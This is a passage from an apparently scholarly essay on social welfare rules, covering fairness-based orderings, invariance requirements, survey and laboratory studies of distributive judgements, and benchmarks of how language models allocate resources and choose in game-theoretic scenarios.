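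In Fleurbaey's example, the stock is 11 units of each good. If Ann and Brian both value the second good three times as much as the first, each has a fraction of 0.5 in P, while in Q Ann has 0.59 and Brian has 0.41. The rule therefore chooses P, where neither envies the other. If both value the first good three times as much as the second, the rule chooses Q.

The rule also avoids the cycle that arose when Kim and Lee disagreed about the importance of mobility and education, because it gives up the principle that a person with more of everything must be better off. If the reference bundle is 10 of each functioning, Kim with (2, 8) has a fraction of 0.35 and Lee with (1, 7) has 0.55, so Kim ranks as worse off even though she has more of both. One reason to accept this ranking is that Kim has little of what she cares about most. Fleurbaey (2007) argues in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*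 that a fairness approach can save part of the principle. Under this rule, the principle still holds between people whose bundles are both fractions of the reference bundle.

### Why the worst off get absolute priority

Fleurbaey and Maniquet prove that a concern for equality much weaker than leximin leads to absolute priority for the worse off. This rules out adding up the fractions or their square roots instead. Their principle of *transfer among equals* applies to two people with the same preferences, one of whom has more of every good. If the richer person gives the poorer one some of each good, with nothing lost in the transfer, and still has more of everything, the result is at least as good as before.

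This, together with unchanged-contour independence and indifference between allocations that everyone finds equally good, implies that a gain to the poorer person can justify a much larger loss to the richer one. Suppose Ann has (5, 5), Brian has (20, 20), and both care only about the total number of items. Then it is at least as good for Ann to have (6, 6) and Brian (18.2, 18.2), although he loses 1.8 of each good and she gains only 1.

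Ann's indifference curve through (5, 5) contains the bundles with 10 items, and her curve through (6, 6) contains those with 12. By independence, we may change both people's preferences between these curves. We add a tilted curve on which (10.8, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 9.2). It fits between the other two because these bundles contain 11.8 and 10.2 items.

| Step | Ann | Brian |
|---|---|---|
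| Start | (5, 5) | (20, 20) |
| Ann swaps for an equally good bundle | (9.9, 0.1) | (20, 20) |
| Brian gives Ann 0.9 of each good | (10.8, 1) | (19.1, 19.1) |
| Ann swaps for an equally good bundle | (1, 9.2) | (19.1, 19.1) |
| Brian gives Ann 0.9 of each good | (1.9, 10.1) | (18.2, 18.2) |
| Ann swaps for an equally good bundle | (6, 6) | (18.2, 18.2) |

No step makes things worse. Ann receives 1.8 of each good in total but ends up only as well off as if she had received 1. With more curves between her initial and final ones, she could receive more goods for the same improvement, so her gain can justify any loss, however large, as long as Brian still has more of everything. The final comparison also holds for the original preferences, because the curves through the initial and final bundles haven't changed.

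A second theorem replaces unchanged-contour independence with separability. Its transfer principle also covers people with different preferences, if the recipient's indifference curve remains entirely below the giver's. This theorem also leads to absolute priority for the worst off. Neither theorem determines who is worst off, and Fleurbaey and Maniquet note that some rule of this kind could reflect even the views of free-market libertarians.

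I think the transfer principle is the weak point, because it measures transfers in goods. When Ann goes from (9.9, 0.1) to (10.8, 1), she reaches a curve that also contains about (5.46, 5.46). By her own standards she has gained only 0.46 of each good over (5, 5), while Brian has lost 0.9. A planner who adds up the fractions would reject this transfer, and that seems reasonable. Adler and Decancq report a similar argument from 2018 by Kristof Bosmans and colleagues that a transfer from rich to poor can take goods from someone who values them greatly and give them to someone who hardly values them.

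### Choosing the reference bundle

The choice of reference bundle can reverse a ranking. In another of Fleurbaey's examples, each row shows amounts that a person finds equally good:

| | Bread alone | Water alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | 8 |
| Ann | 10 | 6 |
| Brian | 8 | 12 |
| Brian | 6 | 10 |

Whether it is better to give Ann 10 loaves and Brian 8, or Ann 12 and Brian 6, depends on which good is the reference. If bread is the reference, the first division is better, because the worse-off person has 8 loaves instead of 6. If water is the reference, Ann's 10 loaves count as 6 jugs and Brian's 8 count as 12, while Ann's 12 loaves count as 8 jugs and Brian's 6 count as 10. The second division is then better, because the worse-off person has the equivalent of 8 jugs instead of 6.

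Fleurbaey uses the example to argue that a ranking should depend on what is available. When there is only bread, most people would prefer dividing it 10 and 8. A planner who had to keep that ranking whatever was available would also have to prefer dividing water 6 and 12 to dividing it 8 and 10, even where there was no bread. Using the total stock as the reference avoids this. Only the proportions of goods in the stock matter, so doubling the amount of every good leaves the ranking unchanged.

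In his book review, *Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, Adler objects that a planner should first decide which outcomes are better and then consider which are possible. He also doubts that the whole stock of resources is ever available for redistribution. If it were, the planner would never need to rank inefficient allocations.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet's partial reply is that a ranking that ignores the stock of resources and satisfies weak Pareto may fail to select an equal split even when that split is efficient. Adler answers that people with equal bundles but different preferences may not be equally well off. They therefore disagree about whether justice requires equal resources or equal welfare, which the theorem can't settle.

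Fleurbaey sees a three-way conflict behind Arrow's theorem. A planner who respects unanimous preferences cannot do all of the following:

- use only people's preferences, without comparing utilities
- ignore their preferences over bundles that are not available
- ignore which bundles are available

The egalitarian-equivalent ordering gives up the last of these. A planner could keep it by using the same reference bundle everywhere, such as the poverty threshold for each good, but would then have to consider how people rank fractions of that bundle even when those fractions are unavailable.

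Another of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's rules uses prices instead of a reference direction. It values each person's bundle at the lowest cost of a bundle that person finds equally good, and sets the prices so that the lowest of these values is as high as possible. If people prefer mixtures to extremes, the rule's best allocations are the ones that a market produces when everyone has the same budget, as in Dworkin's auction. But the rule violates separability, so the preferences of someone whose bundle doesn't change can affect how it ranks everyone else's bundles.

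### Happiness and needs

If Ann has all the bread and Brian has all the water, their fractions are equal, but Ann might be delighted with her food while Brian is miserable. Fleurbaey replies that the fractions measure resources, as valued by the people who hold them, and suggests the word "wealthfarism" for this approach. Ignoring satisfaction makes sense if people are responsible for it. Brian is plausibly responsible for his unhappiness if it comes from expecting a banquet, but not if he is depressed.

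Adler would prefer to rank outcomes with a prioritarian formula based on comparable utilities. He concedes that there is no established method for constructing such utilities while respecting people's different preferences, and says his criticism is therefore perhaps not a criticism at all. A practical advantage of the fractions is that a planner can estimate them from choices between bundles.

Needs are a more serious problem. If income is the only good, a person's fraction is their share of total income. The rule then gives an ill or disabled person the same income as anyone else. Sen made the same objection to primary goods.

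One answer is to treat health as part of a person's bundle, even though nobody can transfer it. Equivalent income does this, but in the earlier example the result depended on whether good health or illness was the reference. Adler and Decancq report that Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert argue for good health. If nobody were ill, we could compare people by income without asking how much they value health, so good health is the natural reference. The person earning £30,000 in that example then counts as having only £20,000, which gives them a claim to support.

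But someone with the same income who has grown used to the illness might give up only £2,000 to be healthy, and would count as having £28,000. The planner would then give less help to people who have learned to live with their condition. Dworkin's insurance avoids this by basing support on the cover people would have bought before they knew whether they would be ill. Both people can then get the same support, but the planner has to guess what cover they would have chosen.

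## Whether the invariance requirements are justified

The theorems that characterize the sum, leximin and the Nash product all use an invariance requirement, and the argument for it looks trivial. If two profiles describe the same lives in different units, the choice between them is arbitrary, so the social ranking should not depend on it.

Sen saw a difficulty with this step in 1977. If every welfare number in a profile doubles, this may mean that the unit has halved and nobody's welfare has changed, or that everyone is twice as well off. Under the invariance requirement, the ranking must stay the same in both cases. Sen found this reasonable for a change of unit but "quite a restriction" for a real improvement, because a planner may want the ranking to depend on how well off people are on average.

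### A real loss that looks like a change of unit

Sen did not propose a solution. Morreau and Weymark illustrate the problem with two people whose utility could be their life expectancy, measured in years or half-years. A planner considers 25 years the minimum acceptable. If both people reach the minimum in both outcomes, she compares the sums of utilities. Otherwise she compares the lowest utility in each outcome.

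| Situation | Unit | x | y | Minimum | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives | Years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | x |
| Lives half as long | Years | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | y |
| Lives half as long | Half-years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | y |

The planner switches to y when lives become shorter, because someone in x then falls below the minimum. Her rule never produces a cycle, because it ranks every outcome in which everyone reaches the minimum above every outcome in which someone doesn't.

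The standard invariance and independence conditions nevertheless imply that halving everyone's life can't change the ranking of x and y. Invariance requires the same ranking whether we count the shorter lives in years or half-years, which is sensible. But independence requires the same ranking whenever the numbers for x and y are the same, so it treats the original lives in years like the shorter lives in half-years. Raschka compares this mistake to equating a Celsius reading with the same number in Fahrenheit.

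This rule has an unattractive jump. It ranks (25, 70) above (30, 30) but (24.9, 70) below it. But the same two conditions also forbid Sakamoto's rule, which gives extra weight to income below a poverty line and changes smoothly, so the problem doesn't depend on the jump.

Morreau and Weymark propose a functional whose inputs are the scales as well as the utilities. Independence then applies only to profiles on the same scale, and invariance applies only when the numbers and the scale change together, as when a minimum of 25 years becomes 50 half-years. The planner has a separate ordering of lists for each scale. Once she has chosen the ordering for years, invariance determines the one for half-years.

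Invariance then no longer narrows the choice of rule. Under cardinal unit comparability, strong Pareto and anonymity previously allowed only ranking by the sum of utilities. If everyone uses the same scale, they now allow any ordering that treats people alike and ranks an alternative higher when someone gains and no one loses. Even with ordinal utilities and no comparisons between people, dictatorship is no longer the only possible rule.

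Morreau and Weymark compare this escape from Arrow's theorem to the use of grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have proposed ranking things such as wines by their median grade. If a judge calls a wine excellent, we learn more than that she prefers it to the others. This works because the judges share an understanding of what "excellent" means. Nobody has written a comparable description of welfare levels, so a planner who wants to use this escape still has to find the additional information.

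### Welfare levels instead of numbers

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) removes the numbers, since a person's welfare, like their height, is not itself a number. His profiles assign each person a level of welfare in each outcome, and he states directly how the levels are related. The levels form a ranking if we can compare only levels, and the gaps between them are also ranked if we can compare gains. A ratio scale requires a way of combining levels that works like addition. The welfarism theorem still holds, because its proof doesn't use arithmetic.

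This framework has no unit to change, so doubling everyone's welfare must be a real change in welfare. Invariance is then the moral claim that such a change must not affect how two outcomes compare. That claim may be true, but the arbitrariness of units is no longer a reason to accept it.

One of Nebel's examples uses only comparisons of welfare levels. The planner picks a level and prefers the outcome with more people above it, using leximin to break ties. In the lists below, the numbers show only the order of the levels. If the planner picks 5, (1, 6) ranks above (4, 4), because it has one person above 5 instead of none. Now suppose everyone becomes better off, and the lists become (6, 8) and (7, 7). The order of the levels is the same, but everyone is above 5, so leximin ranks (7, 7) higher. The rule therefore violates invariance without using the size of any gain. It also satisfies strong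 Pareto, anonymity and separability, which were supposed to leave only leximin and leximax.

With a special level of 50, the rule rejects the earlier policy that helps one person slightly at great cost to a thousand others. The rule also has absurd implications, such as ranking (1, 51) above (49, 49), but it only has to be possible to serve as a counterexample.

Nebel has similar counterexamples to several other theorems:

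| Comparisons available | What the theorem allows | Rule that escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own gains | Only dictatorship | Divide each person's gain by a chosen gap in that person's welfare, then add |
| Levels and gains, with continuity and separability | Only the sum | Give extra weight to welfare below a chosen level |
| Ratios across people, including negative welfare | No continuous prioritarian rule | Use an exponential rule whose parameter is a fixed amount of welfare |

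Nebel argues by analogy that the rule in the first row doesn't compare people, though it may seem to. We could note that one object is colder than the boiling point of water and another has more mass than the standard kilogram, without comparing the first object's temperature with the second one's mass. This is a fair defence of the rule's logic, but it doesn't help a planner choose the gaps. Robbins's visitor could propose gaps a tenth as large for members of his caste, which would give their gains ten times the weight.

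The 1977 characterization of utilitarianism has a different weakness. Its proof treats (0, 2) and (2, 0) as equally good because swapping the numbers in one gives the other. But under unit comparability, there is no fact about whether the first person's 2 is the same level as the second person's 2. If anonymity is stated without numbers, it therefore implies nothing about this case, and Nebel has to replace it with a stronger condition, that only the sizes of gains and losses matter, not who has them.

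That condition and strong Pareto lead to the sum even without invariance. Suppose that in moving from y to x, Ann gains 2 and Bob loses 2. In moving back, Bob gains 2 and Ann loses 2, so the gain and the loss are the same as before. If x is at least as good as y, then y must be at least as good as x, and they tie. The proof is short because the new condition is almost the conclusion itself, and an egalitarian has no reason to accept that condition.

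The philosopher Isaac Levi warned in 1990 that a planner who adopts an invariance condition need not accept the matching assumption about what we can measure or compare. A utilitarian, for example, may believe that we can tell who is worse off and still use a rule that ignores this, because she considers it morally irrelevant. Nebel adds that lacking information doesn't, by itself, commit us to an invariance condition.

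The issue extends beyond welfare. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that plausible conditions for combining several dimensions cannot all be met when the dimensions have different types of scale. For example, well-being might depend on pleasure, measured on a ratio scale, and on the contemplation of beauty, which we can only rank. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) reply that the theorem relies on an overly restrictive view of how measurement limits aggregation.

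### What could make one level special

All of these counterexamples give special importance to some level or amount of welfare. A defender of invariance can ask why the threshold should be at 5 and not at 6 if nothing in the nature of welfare distinguishes them.

Nebel replies that the threshold belongs to the moral rule, not to welfare. A collector who keeps only rocks above a certain hardness on the Mohs scale is still using an ordinal scale. Likewise, the law of radioactive decay contains a fixed time for each substance, such as its half-life, but this doesn't give time a natural unit. On his view, the location of the threshold could be a brute fact about which distributions are better.

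The analogies show that special levels are coherent, but give no reason to believe in any particular one. The collector can choose a threshold to suit himself, and physicists can measure a half-life, but a planner has only her moral judgements about cases, and other people may judge differently.

Nebel himself looks for the best argument for invariance. He formulates a general principle, *automorphism invariance*, which requires the ranking of outcomes to stay the same under any change that preserves all the relations between welfare levels. If we can compare only gaps between levels, for example, raising everyone's welfare by the same amount in every outcome is such a change. If we can tell how well off people are only by comparing them with other people and other outcomes, we could never detect this change. We could then not always know the right ranking if it depended on the change.

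Nebel accepts that some moral truths may be unknowable. Many rankings would still be clear, for instance when one outcome is better for everyone.

A bolder argument is that an undetectable change is not a real change. Some philosophers similarly deny that everything could have had twice its actual mass. Nebel points out that physicists know from the laws of nature which changes are undetectable, whereas the moral laws are what is in dispute here. Our confidence that one outcome is better than another might itself be evidence of how well off people are. He adds that we also can't detect whether an evil demon is producing all our experiences, but we don't conclude that a world with such a demon is the same as a world without one.

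He takes simplicity more seriously than any other consideration. Other things being equal, a theory without special levels is better. One violation of the principle, which he calls "grotesque", is to pick an arbitrary utility function for each person in a group whose welfare we can only rank, then add up the numbers. This is like ranking objects by their mass in grams plus their height in inches. But he thinks a good enough moral reason can outweigh the loss of simplicity.

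A special level is easier to defend when we can describe it. A planner can explain what it means to die at 25 or be unable to afford enough food, and can recognise these conditions in different societies. If her data are unexplained ratings from 1 to 10, she can't apply a threshold even if the correct moral theory contains one. She should then respect invariance when using her data, but that doesn't settle which outcome is better.

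### Missing information and meaningless comparisons

Roberts likewise distinguishes comparisons that have no meaning from comparisons we lack the information to make. He finds the standard approach restrictive even under full comparability, where a rule can't distinguish abject poverty from unlimited riches.

The restrictions also affect planners who value things other than welfare. Suppose two people have utilities of (7, 7) in a free society and (9, 9) in a coercive one, and the planner sums the utilities and adds a bonus of 6 for freedom. The free society ranks higher, 20 to 18. Multiplying the utilities by 10 reverses the ranking, 146 to 180, so full comparability doesn't allow this rule. Roberts shows that when a planner uses weighted sums, facts such as coercion can influence only the weights that different people receive. With unit comparability alone, they can't influence the weights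 either. If we can compare only levels, a planner could judge coercive societies by their worst-off member and free ones by their median member, but most defenders of freedom don't have such a rule in mind.

These limits again depend on treating the bonus as a number without a unit. If freedom is worth a certain amount of welfare, the bonus changes from 6 to 60 when the unit of welfare changes, and the free society still ranks higher.

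Roberts also finds that utility numbers contain more information than independence seems to allow. Suppose moving from y to x benefits one person and harms two others, and we know only that the gain is larger than either loss. A gain of 5 doesn't make up for losses of 4 and 3, but a gain of 10 does, so a utilitarian can't rank x and y. Roberts proves that if planners may use only the order of the gains and losses between the two outcomes, the only non-dictatorial rule left adds up the utilities of two people and ignores everyone else.

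Utilitarians usually avoid this result by using other outcomes to construct the numbers. Suppose the person who loses 4 has 14 in y and 10 in x, and would have 17 in a third outcome, z. This person's gap between y and z equals the other person's loss of 3, so the gap between x and z equals the two losses combined, and we can compare it directly with the gain. Independence prevents the planner from using z once the numbers exist, but the numbers may depend on z.

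Roberts recommends estimating missing comparisons instead of giving up on them. If a utilitarian knows only each person's ranking, she has no reason to expect one step in it to be larger than another, so she can treat all steps as equal. This produces the Borda count, which violates independence, but the violation comes from estimating something she has reason to care about.

Partial information can also be enough. Sen observed that we can easily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Suppose we know only that one unit of the first person's utility is worth between half a unit and two units of the second's. In a move from (9, 9) to (4, 16), the first person then loses between 2.5 and 10 of the second person's units, which may be more or less than the second person's gain of 7. A move from (9, 9) to (4, 25) is an improvement throughout this range,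 because the second person's gain of 16 exceeds the largest possible loss. Roberts suggests assigning probabilities to the possible units and ranking two outcomes when one is very likely to have the larger sum.

### Favouring someone only for a reason

In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Hamburg, Raschka links information to rules without assuming an invariance requirement. He starts from comparisons of welfare in a single profile, such as a judgement that a poor person gains more from $100 than a rich person loses, and derives numbers only where these comparisons justify them. He finds that a single-profile version of the standard argument for utilitarianism still contains a strong invariance requirement about real changes, so using one profile isn't enough to avoid the problem.

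His main condition, *fundamental equity*, applies when one outcome is better for Ann, the other is better for Bob, and nobody else is affected. Society may favour Ann's outcome only if her gain would be larger than Bob's or would start from a lower level. He combines this condition with strong Pareto and some assumptions about the variety of possible outcomes.

| What we can compare between people | Rules that remain |
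|---|---|
| Neither levels nor gains | Majority rule, and only in special cases where it produces no cycles |
| Levels only | Leximin |
| Gains only | The sum |
| Levels and gains | A large family, including leximin, the sum, prioritarian rules and Gini rules |

This supports the older theorems about leximin and the sum. A planner who can't compare gains has no basis for saying that the better-off person has more at stake, so she must side with the worse-off person.

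Even one gap in the comparisons causes trouble. Suppose Ann does best in x, less well in z and worst in y, while Bob does equally badly in x and z, and better in y. If we can't compare Ann's gains or starting level with Bob's, society may not favour either of them in a choice between x and y, so these outcomes must tie. For the same reason, z and y must tie. So x and z must also tie, although x is better for Ann and no worse for Bob. Raschka avoids this by taking the missing comparisons from the preferences of an ethical observer, which brings back the difficulties of extended sympathy.

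Raschka's condition, fundamental equity, allows the switch in Morreau and Weymark's example, where the planner first favours the person with more to gain and then, after everyone's life is halved, favours the one with the lower starting level. But if we can compare only levels, the condition rules out Nebel's ranking of (1, 6) above (4, 4), because the second person starts from a higher level and we can't say that she gains more. Someone who believes in a threshold will reply that lifting a person above it is a reason in itself, which the condition leaves out.

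## What people and language models choose when welfare is divided

Arguments about these rules often end with a judgement about a case, such as whether a thousand people should lose a lot so that one person can gain a little. Philosophers usually consult their own judgement. Since the late 1970s, economists and political scientists have also asked large numbers of people about such cases, and researchers have recently begun to test language models too.

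### The same numbers as needs and as tastes

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked applicants to the Hebrew University how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados fairly between Jones and Smith. In one version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from each piece of either fruit. In another version, they want the fruit for its taste. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either.

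| Division | Utilities of Jones and Smith | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets 6 of both fruits | (600, 600) | 8% | 9% |
| Jones gets 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | (600, 900) | 0% | 4% |
| Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | (800, 800) | 82% | 28% |
| Jones gets 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | (900, 750) | 8% | 24% |
| Jones gets 12 grapefruit, Smith the rest | (1,200, 600) | 2% | 35% |

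Leximin selects (800, 800) in both versions, and maximizing the sum selects (1,200, 600). Most people chose the leximin division in the version about needs, but the sum-maximizing division was the most popular choice in the version about tastes.

The gap widened when Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered Smith's number from 50 to 20. Leximin then gives Smith more fruit to compensate. When the number described Smith's metabolism, 82% of a new group chose this division. When it described what he would pay, only 6% did, and 47% chose the division with the largest sum. Like Dworkin, these people seem to have held Smith responsible for his tastes but not for his body.

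In *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, Gaertner (2011) reads these results as evidence against welfarism. A welfarist can reply that the numbers measure different things. Smith may fall ill if he lacks a vitamin, but he isn't badly off just because he would pay little for an avocado.

This reply works less well against another of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's problems about needs. Jones needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, and to absorb it he needs half as much of a second vitamin, found only in avocados. Smith needs only the second vitamin. The possible pairs of utilities are the same as in the first problem, but only 37% of 110 people chose (800, 800), and 38% chose (1,200, 600). One explanation is that (1,200, 600) now gives each man half of the avocados, the only fruit they both need. A welfarist would have to argue that a milligram of one vitamin for Jones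 may not be worth a milligram of the other for Smith.

People were also willing to compare numbers that have no common scale, so the popularity of a comparison is poor evidence that it is meaningful. In another version of the problem, nobody knows how much of the vitamin the fruit contains. Jones believes there are 100 milligrams in a grapefruit and none in an avocado, while Smith believes there are 50 in each. Just over half of 145 people chose the division that gives each man 800 milligrams according to his own belief, although at least one of these beliefs must be false. More than half of a group of 44 economists and graduate students made the same choice after having several weeks to think about it.

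### How much aversion to inequality the answers imply

A planner who uses an Atkinson ordering has to choose γ, its inequality-aversion parameter, and might estimate it from answers like these. In the first needs problem, the ordering ranks (800, 800) above (900, 750) only if γ is above about 7.8, so the 82% who chose equality seem extremely averse to inequality.

But Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tried a version in which Smith gets only 9.1 milligrams from each piece of fruit. An equal division gives each man about 200 milligrams, and only 38% of 52 people chose it. Another 27% chose a division that gives Jones 600 and Smith 164, which an Atkinson ordering ranks above equality only if γ is below about 4.4. If most people had a γ above 7.8, most would have chosen equality here too. The two groups contained different people, but the fall from 82% to 38% is too large to be due to chance.

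A simpler explanation is that people like exact equality but give it up when one person would have to lose too much for the other's gain. In the first problem, moving from (900, 750) to equality means Jones loses 2 milligrams for each one that Smith gains. In the later version, moving from (600, 164) to equality means he loses 11. A value of γ estimated from one set of options may therefore predict people's judgements badly when the options change.

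### Hammond equity as the number of losers grows

Gaertner tested Hammond equity, the principle that favours a worse-off person's gain over a better-off person's loss whatever the amounts. Between 1989 and 2003 he gave 418 economics and business students at the University of Osnabrück a case much like one of Harsanyi's, in which a sum of money can either help a disabled person learn some basic skills for daily life or pay for an intelligent child's education. The disabled person is worse off than the child either way, so Hammond equity requires helping the disabled person. Gaertner then added a second, third and fourth child who would miss out.

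| Children who miss out | Chose the disabled person in 1989 | Chose the disabled person in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 86% |
| 2 | 85% | 61% |
| 3 | 77% | 39% |
| 4 | 72% | 33% |

The first row supports leximin less strongly than it may seem to. The students who switched don't accept Hammond equity in general, because it can't be limited to conflicts between two people, as the case with a thousand losers showed. They may have helped the disabled person at first because becoming less dependent on others seemed a larger gain than one child's education. Gaertner gave them only the order of the welfare levels, but they could also infer from the story how large the gains are.

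The decline over time remains after Gaertner adjusts for age, sex, work experience and parents' occupation. He found a similar decline in a second case, in which a country recovering from dictatorship can get a large loan only if it denies workers the right to strike and to choose their occupation freely. The share of students who defended these rights, no matter how many groups the loan would benefit, fell from 74% to 36%. For the first case, Gaertner mentions Germany's underfunded universities and its disappointing results in international school tests as possible causes of the decline. If he is right, the answers partly reflect what students thought about education at the time, as well as how they weigh one person's claim against several others'.

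### Groups behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose without knowing their own position. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, put the question to groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Each group discussed how to distribute incomes and then voted by secret ballot. In most sessions, the experimenters assigned the incomes at random after the vote and paid the students accordingly. The students could propose their own principles, but they started with four:

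- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

Of the 81 groups that made a choice, one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. About three quarters chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, which was the favourite at all four universities. When the rules required unanimity, only seven groups failed to agree, all of them in Warsaw, where the session ended after one failed vote.

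*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), an earlier paper on these experiments, concludes that people consider the size of gains and losses and not just their order. A guaranteed minimum also requires an absolute level, which even cardinal full comparability doesn't provide. At the three North American universities, the average minimum was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, slightly above the $10,000 that the researchers treated as the poverty level. This suggests that many people believe in the kind of special level that the usual invariance requirements exclude, though they disagree about where it lies. The average in Warsaw was about $19,700, and the groups within each university also differed.

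These results count heavily against maximising the lowest income, but less against Harsanyi's view. He wanted to maximise average utility, not average income, and a guaranteed minimum income can raise average utility if extra income adds less to the utility of richer people.

It is also unclear whether choices behind a veil express a view about justice or only caution. Bjerk concluded from another laboratory experiment (*In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, 2016) that most people wanted redistribution as insurance against their own bad luck, not to increase equality. The 1987 results don't fit this explanation well, because participants more willing to take risks were slightly more favourable to Rawls's principle, and caution should have produced the opposite pattern. But the correlation was weak (0.167), and the stakes were tens of dollars rather than a lifetime's income.

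### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, ran five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, where the other three members were really bots. Some positions were much more productive than others. Participants decided whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the best positions. Some knew their own position when they chose, and others did not.

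In the first four studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high for participants behind the veil, who didn't know their position, as for those who did. The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst off behind the veil repeated their choice even though it now meant losing the assistant's help, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their position. Choices to maximise the harvest were less stable. Of the people who had made them behind the veil, 29% repeated them against their own interest.

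Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect to concern for fairness. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2%. This is some evidence against the insurance explanation, but people gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who has just helped the worst off is likely to mention fairness. The wording of the options may also have influenced people's choices. In the fifth study, which called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words, the veil had no statistically significant effect.

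The studies offered only two options, so they can't distinguish leximin from a milder priority for the worse off or from a guaranteed minimum. The researchers told PsyPost that they would like to see whether the results hold in other applications of AI and in more cultures (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023).

### Whether agreement makes a rule right

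Yaari and Bar-Hillel argue that we should test a theory of justice against people's moral judgements, much as we test a scientific theory against observations. They follow Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which we revise principles and judgements until they fit together, so we can eventually reject some judgements that conflict with a good enough theory. Frohlich and Oppenheimer give agreement more authority, holding that choices made under impartial conditions have a claim to be fair if the participants' backgrounds don't explain them.

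But impartial people can still be wrong, because they may misjudge how a rule would work or fail to imagine what it is like to be disabled. Gaertner's students judged other people's claims rather than their own, yet the majority view about the case with four children reversed within 14 years, and if majority agreement made an answer right, the right answer would have reversed too.

Such evidence is more useful for showing which information people consider relevant. A planner who ignores the difference between needs and tastes, or who has no way to recognise poverty, should expect objections. She may still be right, but she has to explain why so many people's judgements are mistaken. Citizens' willingness to accept a rule also matters because they have to live under the rules their government adopts, even if their acceptance doesn't show that the rule is correct.

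### How language models allocate

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models as allocators. Each model assigned a long series of mathematics and reading questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. The researchers treated each question as a job opportunity, so a recipient that got more questions counted as better off. They measured equality as 1 minus the Gini index of the number of questions each recipient received, and efficiency as correct answers relative to their cost. The overall score was the product of the two. For comparison, they also tested several simple rules.

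| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that favours whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule that favours the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok-4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency. All 20 models produced more inequality than random choice, but they gained surprisingly little efficiency. The most efficient model scored 69.5, not much more than half the efficiency rule's score, and Grok-4 was barely more efficient than random choice. Random choice also had a higher overall score than 15 of the models. These results look more like poor allocation than a commitment to total output. According to Shi and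 colleagues, one cause is that some of the weaker allocators relied on the ratings they saw at the start instead of on how recipients performed.

"Utilitarian" is also misleading. If a recipient's welfare is the number of questions it receives, total welfare is almost the same however the model assigns them, and differs only because wrong answers lead to extra attempts. A utilitarian who cared only about the recipients would therefore be nearly indifferent between assignments. The benchmark measures a trade-off between equality and productivity, not between two ways of combining people's welfare.

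The models' allocations were easy to change. In a test of ten models, threatening a penalty for inequality or promising a reward for equality raised the equality score by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 or 7 points. Presenting fairness as valuable in itself raised equality by only 0.02. When DeepSeek-V3 had to reason in one sentence, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. A model's allocations in one setting are therefore weak evidence that it follows a stable rule. Newer models have also replaced the ones in this test, so the ranking is out of date.

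Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios in which two parties each choose between two actions, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons. The researchers compared the sum of the two parties' payoffs, the lower payoff, and the Nash product measured from each party's worst possible payoff. The three formulas select the same outcomes in 90% of the scenarios. All the disagreements occur in versions of Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down, but both do worst if neither does. For example:

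| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both back down | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 12 × 12 = 144 |
| Only the second backs down | (6, 2) | 8 | 2 | 14 × 10 = 140 |
| Neither backs down | (−8, −8) | −16 | −8 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

The sum ranks the first two outcomes the same, while the other two formulas rank the equal one higher. Cobben and colleagues used only symmetric games, in which neither party starts out worse off, so the high rate of agreement doesn't show that the choice of rule rarely matters. Nobody in these games is like Smith with his poor metabolism or Gaertner's disabled person, who benefit less from the same resources or are worse off whatever happens.

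On average, the models chose the action with the highest total payoff 61% of the time, with rates ranging from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude 4.5 Opus. However, each model was choosing on behalf of one party. A model that recommends building the weapons may be serving that party's interests, so we can't tell from its choice how it would rank the outcomes for both parties.

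## Which rules an AI system's information can support

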